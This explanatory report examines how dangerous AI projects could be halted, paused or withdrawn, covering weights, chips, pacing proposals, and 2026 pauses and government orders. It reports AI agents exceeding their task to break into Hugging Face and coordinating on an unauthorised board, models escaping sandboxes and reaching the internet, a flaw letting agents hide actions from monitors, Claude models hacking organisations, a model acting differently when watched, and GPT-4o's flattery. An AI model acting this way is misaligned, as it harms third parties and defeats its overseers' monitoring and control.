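# Halting a Dangerous AI Project After Its Knowledge Has Spread

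## What an AI project consists of and what stopping it means

An AI project is an organised effort to build and run an artificial intelligence system. It uses people, computer chips, data and code to produce a trained model, which the developer may keep private, sell access to or give away. Halting a project means stopping some defined part of this work with no date set for resuming it. Most proposals for a halt concern frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and the fears behind the proposals vary. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four: loss of human control over the systems, malicious use, war or instability from an arms race, and extreme concentration of power.

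A company that stops before it has trained anything has little to undo. Undoing the work is harder once the model exists, some of its makers have changed jobs, and copies of their code and results sit on machines they do not control. How much a halt can still achieve then depends on how such a model is made, because each stage of the work leaves something behind.

### From data to a running model

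The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, identifies three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. This calculation runs on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers own or rent in large data centres. Algorithms are the methods that turn calculation into capability. As they improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability.

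The model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing nodes arranged in layers and joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. To build the model, the developer first collects and filters a vast body of text, images and other data. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

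Post-training prepares the base model for use. Engineers train it further on selected material and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The score may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Post-training takes less compute than pretraining but more labour. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A ban on very large pretraining runs would leave developers free to use both methods. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis accordingly treat restrictions on training, post-training and use as separate powers that a government might need.

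Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has this file and suitable chips can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. A company with millions of customers needs far more because it runs many copies at once. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who obtains the finished file avoids nearly all of that expense.

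Customers rarely use a model on its own. The developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and tools for searching the web, to make an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Someone who copies only the weights gets the model without the filters.

### The parts of a project

A project that serves users has at least six distinct parts: the running system, the weights, the code, the chips, the people, and the results they have published. The table below rates each one. Its entries on weights and chips rest mainly on Barnett. The entry on people rests partly on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty. The entry on code is an inference from the fact that code, like weights, is a file.

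| Part | How easily others can copy it | What outsiders can see | Whether anyone can destroy it or take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running system | Easily, for someone with the weights and a few chips | Much of a public service; little of a system that a company uses only internally | The operator can switch it off, and on again |
| Model weights | Very easily | Little, unless the developer publishes them | The holder can delete a copy but cannot prove that no others remain |
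| Code | Very easily | Little, unless the developer publishes it | As for weights |
| Chips | Not at all without an advanced factory | Large data centres are conspicuous; small or smuggled clusters are not | The owner can disconnect or destroy them, and inspectors can confirm it |
| People and their skills | Slowly, by training and working with others | Something: the field is small and a move by a well-known researcher attracts notice | People can change work; they keep what they know |
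| Published results | Instantly | Everything | No |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and favour preparing for a worldwide halt, so their optimism about what governments could control deserves some suspicion. Their admissions about the limits of that control are more credible for the same reason. The plainest comes from Barnett, who calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even if a developer deleted every copy and version and truthfully said so, a rival government could not confirm it.

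Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. If a hosting site later removes the file, copies already downloaded still work. A closed model's weights could also spread through theft, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Selling access to a model also allows distillation, in which an engineer trains another model on the first one's outputs to give it similar abilities. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing model to imitate, so it does not directly advance the frontier, but it does bring followers closer to it. The new model keeps its abilities even if the original is later switched off.

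People's knowledge can be explicit or tacit. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, as in papers, code and designs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and by working with others. Documents do not fully convey it, a point familiar from the history of weapons design. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict.

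Chips differ from the other items in the list because they are scarce physical objects. A small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones, using equipment from a handful of suppliers. All five plans that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis compare depend on substantial control over compute, whether by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or limiting manufacture.

### Halt, pause and pacing

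A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Specialists use these terms as loosely as everyone else. Scher and colleagues describe their treaty as a halt, but they want it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest lifting it once there is a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Their treaty is therefore a pause with very demanding conditions, and it could last for decades.

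Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, an American developer, took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely out of service for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, then restored access. A developer can restore a model this way only if it still has the weights.

In a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a change of speed now.

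If chips or methods keep improving during a pause, developers could gain a good deal of capability quickly once it ends. This stored-up capability is called the overhang. The same improvements would also help a covert project, which is AI development that continues in secret in breach of a halt. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two rival powers and finds that, as compute grows during a pause, a secret effort needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which everyone else stopped. The other side then has less time to respond. Ruling out a covert project requires completeness, which in inspections means that a declaration leaves nothing out. A list of data centres can be accurate in every entry and still omit the site that matters.

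### One project, one country, or everyone

People who call for a halt may want to stop one project, stop all the projects in one country, or prevent anyone in the world from building an equivalent system. Those who argue that a halt is easy are often thinking of a single project, while those who answer that it is impossible are often thinking of the whole world.

A company's management or its government can stop a single project, at least by ending the research and switching off the system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments go further, shutting down one troublesome AI system and deleting all its copies. They then recognise that the episode was an early sign of much larger problems and that the general course of AI development still leads towards catastrophe. The scenario assumes that the deletion is complete,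 which nobody could prove today, and every other developer is still in business afterwards.

Stopping all the projects in one country gains time roughly in proportion to that country's lead. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues made the rough judgement that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gap of similar size by a different measure, putting the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, many of which come from Chinese developers. Companies face the same problem as countries. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that AI developers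 increasingly agree a slowdown may soon be necessary, but believe no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

To prevent anyone from building an equivalent system, governments would have to control what any new project needs, in every country where one might start. What happens to the original laboratory would hardly matter. Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the draft treaty also restricts research. Which research to restrict is hard to decide, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets that question aside and catalogues ways to check compliance.

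A worldwide halt need not shut down the AI that people already use. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on advanced AI research could leave ChatGPT and self-driving cars in service. Barnett agrees, provided that no existing model is dangerous in itself or able to help substantially in building one that is. Once such a model exists, governments also have to monitor inference on clusters too small to appear in an ordinary register of data centres. He thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and would much rather governments prevented such models from being trained.

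### A laboratory closes

Suppose a government orders a laboratory to close, and the laboratory obeys. Its model weights are stored with the cloud provider whose data centre it rented. Two of its researchers have already joined a rival. Its main method is in a published paper.

The order stops the laboratory from training a better model and shuts down the public service. However, the copy at the cloud provider still works, and anyone with access to it, whether an administrator, a liquidator or an intruder, needs only a few chips to start the model again. Somebody has to find that copy and delete or guard it, then consider whether there are others.

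The two researchers who joined a rival may have taken no files, but they know which experiments failed and which shortcuts worked, and the rival has chips and money. Even if a court forbids them to hand over documents, they will still have their skill. To keep them from using it, the government would have to restrict the rival's work as well, which would require another government's help if the rival is abroad.

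Retracting the paper would not remove the copies that readers everywhere already have. Those readers no longer need to discover the method themselves, but the paper does not give them the weights or, usually, the training data. A team that wants an equivalent model must still assemble the data, find the chips and pay for a training run.

An official who wanted to stop only this project would have just the weights left to deal with, but if the goal were for no such system to exist anywhere, the official would have removed only one competitor.

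### Knowing how and being able to build

The general case against halts starts from that paper and those researchers, because nobody can unlearn a discovery. Once one group has shown that a thing is possible, others know that the effort is worthwhile, and much of what they need is already in writing. When enough people want the result, someone will get it, so a halt only changes who gets it and when.

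The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the most general form of a related idea, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that the route to a capability matters little in the long run, because if society neglects one line of research, progress elsewhere will eventually either open an indirect route or improve instruments and understanding so much that the direct route takes only a tiny effort.

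Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could fail. A technology could be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people could be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent, successful ban on some kind of AI would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture against such a ban comes close to assuming the conclusion. The conjecture also sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of fifty years. Bostrom says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions around them, and much of this is what advocates of a pause want time to arrange. The conjecture also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it.

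The general reply to the argument from knowledge is that knowing how to build something is not the same as being able to build it. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives nuclear fission as its classic example, since private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight even though the science is public. Its other examples, from new drugs to hairdressing licences, show that a state can slow down its own citizens, but they support the reply less well when the competitor is another state. For AI, the scarce ingredient would be chips. Someone who has read every paper still cannot at present train a frontier model without access to tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Barnett points out that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature.

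That reply covers building a model but does little about running an existing one, which takes only the weights and a few chips. It also weakens as algorithms become more efficient. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. He ranks losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Apart from whether a halt would be wise, the two sides disagree about how long chips can stay scarce and visible while the number a developer needs keeps shrinking.

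## Pausing work inside an AI company

A pause inside one company is the easiest kind to start, because the company that owns or rents the chips can stop using them at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work more than once in 2026. Each time, the company stopped only some of its work, and the time gained depended largely on which work continued.

### What a company can switch off

A developer can pause work on a model at several stages. It can delay pretraining, or suspend reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. It can block inference that lets the model run code or use tools such as a web browser, since a model under test needs such tools to affect anything outside the test. It can also bar its staff from using a new model, or withhold the model from customers. Withholding a model only from customers does little to slow research, because staff can still use it to help build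 its successor.

Much of the laboratory's work continues during such a pause. Researchers run smaller experiments, look for better training methods and write code, usually with help from existing models. OpenAI acknowledged that its summer pause "did not halt all research". Contracts for chips and data centres run for years, and a pause of a few weeks is no reason to cancel them.

### The Hugging Face incident

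That pause followed an attack by OpenAI's models. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents, and then moved to contain them.

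OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after the first break-in, and after the victim had noticed it. A company can't pause work it doesn't know about, and by then the attack had been over for a week. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had coordinated through more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

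Gaps in monitoring may explain part of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not applied it to every run that used tools. Under the new arrangements, automated detectors watch the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. If the detectors catch the activity, these targets would cut the delay from nine days to about an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the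 inference it watches.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while engineers strengthened the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where models train and take tests.

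OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On 7 August, it had concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, as defined in the company's own safety rules. Staff first did smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about how the model behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

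OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and decided for itself when it had met them. Most of the conditions concerned containment, namely better isolation, fewer shared services and wider monitoring. The company also wanted more evidence of alignment, which was harder to get. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls the pause admirable but reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The pause lasted a few weeks, which was enough time to repair the network but not to determine whether Astra was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was, and OpenAI released it anyway.

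In September, after OpenAI had spent the summer tightening these controls, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded with a second pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not know that the pause was over.

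Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own set-up, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also barred internet access for frontier training. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

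The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

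### Anthropic's August and November measures

Anthropic had found a similar problem. In July, after checking 141,000 evaluation runs, it disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are practice settings, such as simulated computer networks, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The pause applied only to the higher-risk environments, not to the whole reinforcement learning stage of training.

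No incident prompted the next step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he presents the delay as pacing. The delay was mainly meant to give the model's weights better protection against theft and to improve alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress by January.

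Research at Anthropic continued during the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, were to follow. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

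The same essay introduced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, so the company has not bound itself to repeat them.

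### How much time these measures gain

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison shows how much ground Anthropic loses in the race, but the delay may postpone dangerous AI by only a few days.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The group favours a much longer slowdown.

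The gain is so small because a run that starts in January can use methods that were not ready in November, and the chips reserved for it can run experiments or post-training in the meantime. At the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. By a rough calculation, six weeks of progress at that rate makes the same chips about 14% more effective. The late model should therefore be nearly as good as whatever the company would have had by then anyway. The company mainly loses the help that an earlier model would have given researchers during those six weeks.

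A waiting period restricts that help directly. Lifland estimates how much a wait would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work, and the second, which comes later, is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

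The wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by about twice that. This makes sense if AI is doing a growing share of the research, because each generation of models then needs approval before it can be used to develop the next, and the delays add up.

These numbers rest on generous assumptions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, which Anthropic has not promised. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high for the longer wait.

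Waiting periods also depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and there is some outside evidence that it does. After a review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, reports that the estimate had a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If AI's contribution is smaller than it looks, waiting periods will gain less time, though there will also be less runaway progress to slow.

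Anthropic might gain more from its six weeks than the modelled delay captures. Better protection for the weights is useful whenever the model arrives, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. But Amodei has set a much higher target for pacing. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Six weeks would be a small part of that time, even if all of it counted towards the delay.

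### Pauses that a government could order

Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project details the mechanisms in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it wrote in about a week, after the employees' letter of July. The group describes the ideas as tentative but thinks the US government could already impose the simplest of them with almost no preparation.

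The simplest pause would temporarily stop all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government would require companies to use their compute only for outside customers' inference and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies would keep serving customers and earning revenue, but they would have no chips available for frontier training. They could still generate training data in advance and store it for later, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

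The project sees this as a stopgap. For a longer slowdown, it suggests dividing the compute: at least 70% for outside customers, perhaps 25% for safety research, and the remaining 5% for anything else, including training and capabilities experiments. Because the limit covers every kind of capabilities work, a company could not evade it by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It could still evade the limit if an outside customer used the model to produce training data and sold the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

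The safety share raises a harder problem, since much research makes models both safer and more capable, and a regulator would struggle to tell which was intended. The proposed answer is to require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute, so a company that used it for capabilities would have to share the results with its competitors while paying the whole bill. But researchers may avoid testing safety methods on a company's real systems if that means publishing the code. The project would allow some redactions and start the safety share at about 5%, low enough that even its complete misuse would be tolerable, before raising it.

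An alternative to dividing the compute is a much stricter waiting period, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. At first this would slow progress less than the compute limits would, but it would slow progress more once AI was doing most of the research. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research.

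The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of each company's operations, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project admits that this is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules permit a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the project's example, which uses invented inputs, the ceiling might reduce the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75% at full speed to about 40%.

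In the summer the group thought a risk ceiling would be the ideal system if governments could run it competently. By December it was arguing that pacing based on safety assessments was the wrong approach for now, and Lifland preferred limits on research compute. Amodei would instead have a regulator block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. His approach would spare companies with good safeguards, but it requires judging risk, and Lifland doubts that current science can support those judgements without constant dispute. Auditors can count chips with much less argument, although a compute limit slows careful and careless companies alike.

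Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose a milder approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, then give companies that pass it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, so most of their recommendations concern preparation.

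### Who can confirm a pause

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it has started a pretraining run. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway.

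Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in a stock-market filing of 26 October that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. Another LessWrong reader expected an employee to speak out if the delay were a sham. Both arguments make an outright lie less likely, but neither shows what the chips were used for instead.

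In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors and has since begun working with evaluators. OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

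An evaluator with full access could check the announced pause against records of which jobs ran on which chips. For the 14-day rule, the same records would show who had used the new model, but someone would still have to decide whether each use was capabilities research or exempt safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay accepts that an evaluator could make that decision but does not say that anyone checks compliance with the rule or publishes a log.

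Access has also been narrower than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. The blogger thezvi called the promise excellent but thinks it has not been fully kept in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect. METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it ended before the announced delay had properly begun. METR's reports on both companies show that evaluators can find things the developers missed or would not have published. These reviews are not yet continuous supervision, and a company that invites evaluators in can presumably also end their access.

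### Why companies give up pause pledges

A company that pauses alone suffers the losses immediately, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Rodriguez writes that each week of delay lets competitors win customers, investors and the best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its safety framework, under which it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

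In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that when a careful developer stops and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

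That argument is sound if competitors would carry on anyway and if the company's presence at the frontier makes them safer. But the duty to pause now lapses in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Outsiders also have to verify both the state of the company's safeguards and the size of its lead, relying mostly on information from the company itself.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, though no pledge required it to. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders think of pausing. A six-week delay also would not have tested their patience much.

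Amodei wrote in an essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he expects to recognise that situation in time, or why the company would then act on it.

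## Withdrawing a model that people already use

A pause in training leaves the developer's existing models in service. Withdrawing one means cutting it off in the developer's own apps, on the cloud platforms that sell access to it, on customers' private networks, and in other companies' products built on it. The developer controls only its own apps and needs other organisations to act everywhere else. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after launch, which tested this process.

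### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, especially for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks.

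Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which draws on a copy, reports that Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreigners on its own staff. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he did not explain what had prompted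 the order.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit that had caused concern. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If they were right, the order removed a product but left the ability that worried officials available, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other models stayed on sale.

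### The developer's own service

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time, and took effect immediately. It applied only to foreigners, but as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. All its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers could switch to something almost as good.

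Closing a service this way leaves the model's weights intact. The order also did not forbid Anthropic's American employees from using the models for research.

OpenAI also had full control of its own service when it tried to retire GPT-4o, but pressure from users still made it bring the model back. The company removed this popular model from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Some people had organised their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a friend or partner and described losing it as a bereavement. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the sudden removal had been a mistake.

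OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people. Users organised petitions and protests, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It removed GPT-4o from the menu but kept the model running, and software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, the channel by which other programs send requests to a model.

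Families suing OpenAI alleged that GPT-4o's flattering, agreeable manner had contributed to suicides. Critics considered it among the most harmful models, but it was also the one users fought hardest to keep, and the same trait may explain both reactions. A company or government that wants to withdraw a model on safety grounds can't count on the model's users to agree that it is unsafe.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

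Large customers often buy access to a model from a cloud company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), sold Fable 5 both through its own service, Bedrock, and through a platform that Anthropic operated while AWS handled the billing. Anthropic could close its own platform without help, but it needed AWS to cut off access through Bedrock. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the AWS status notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

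No one further down the supply chain had a decision to make. About five hours after Anthropic received the order, APIYI (2026), a small reseller that passes its customers' requests on to AWS, announced that it was suspending Fable 5. Its customers' programs got an error message when they called the model. The government did not even have to know that APIYI existed, because a reseller with no copy of the weights cannot keep selling the model once its supplier stops providing it.

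Hosted models are much easier to withdraw than ordinary software, which keeps working on every machine where somebody has installed it. The weak point is the cloud company that runs the model on its own machines, because revoking customers' access does not remove the files. AWS cooperated at once, but it is an American company under the same government as the developer and had a business relationship to protect. A cloud company in a country that opposed the withdrawal might refuse, leaving the developer to rely on a contract, a foreign court or any technical locks it had built in beforehand.

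### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter, which allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of customers but not the public.

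The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day, about 18 days after the suspension began, and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. To bring the model back, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which makes the product slightly worse for customers.

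The suspension shows that a government and a cooperative company can withdraw a hosted model from the public in an evening. It is weaker evidence about a long halt, because the model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers are likely to have depended on it, and everyone involved was working to bring it back.

### Claude inside the Pentagon

The same government's order to its own agencies is a better measure of dependence. CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reports that on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label American officials normally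 apply to firms from hostile countries.

Trump gave the agencies that used Claude most, including the Pentagon, six months to stop using it, rather than requiring them to stop immediately. At the time, Claude was the only AI model from a leading developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it ran through a partnership with the data company Palantir. Defence officials admitted that disentangling it would be complex, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Unnamed sources told Axios that Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI, might not be a like-for-like substitute.

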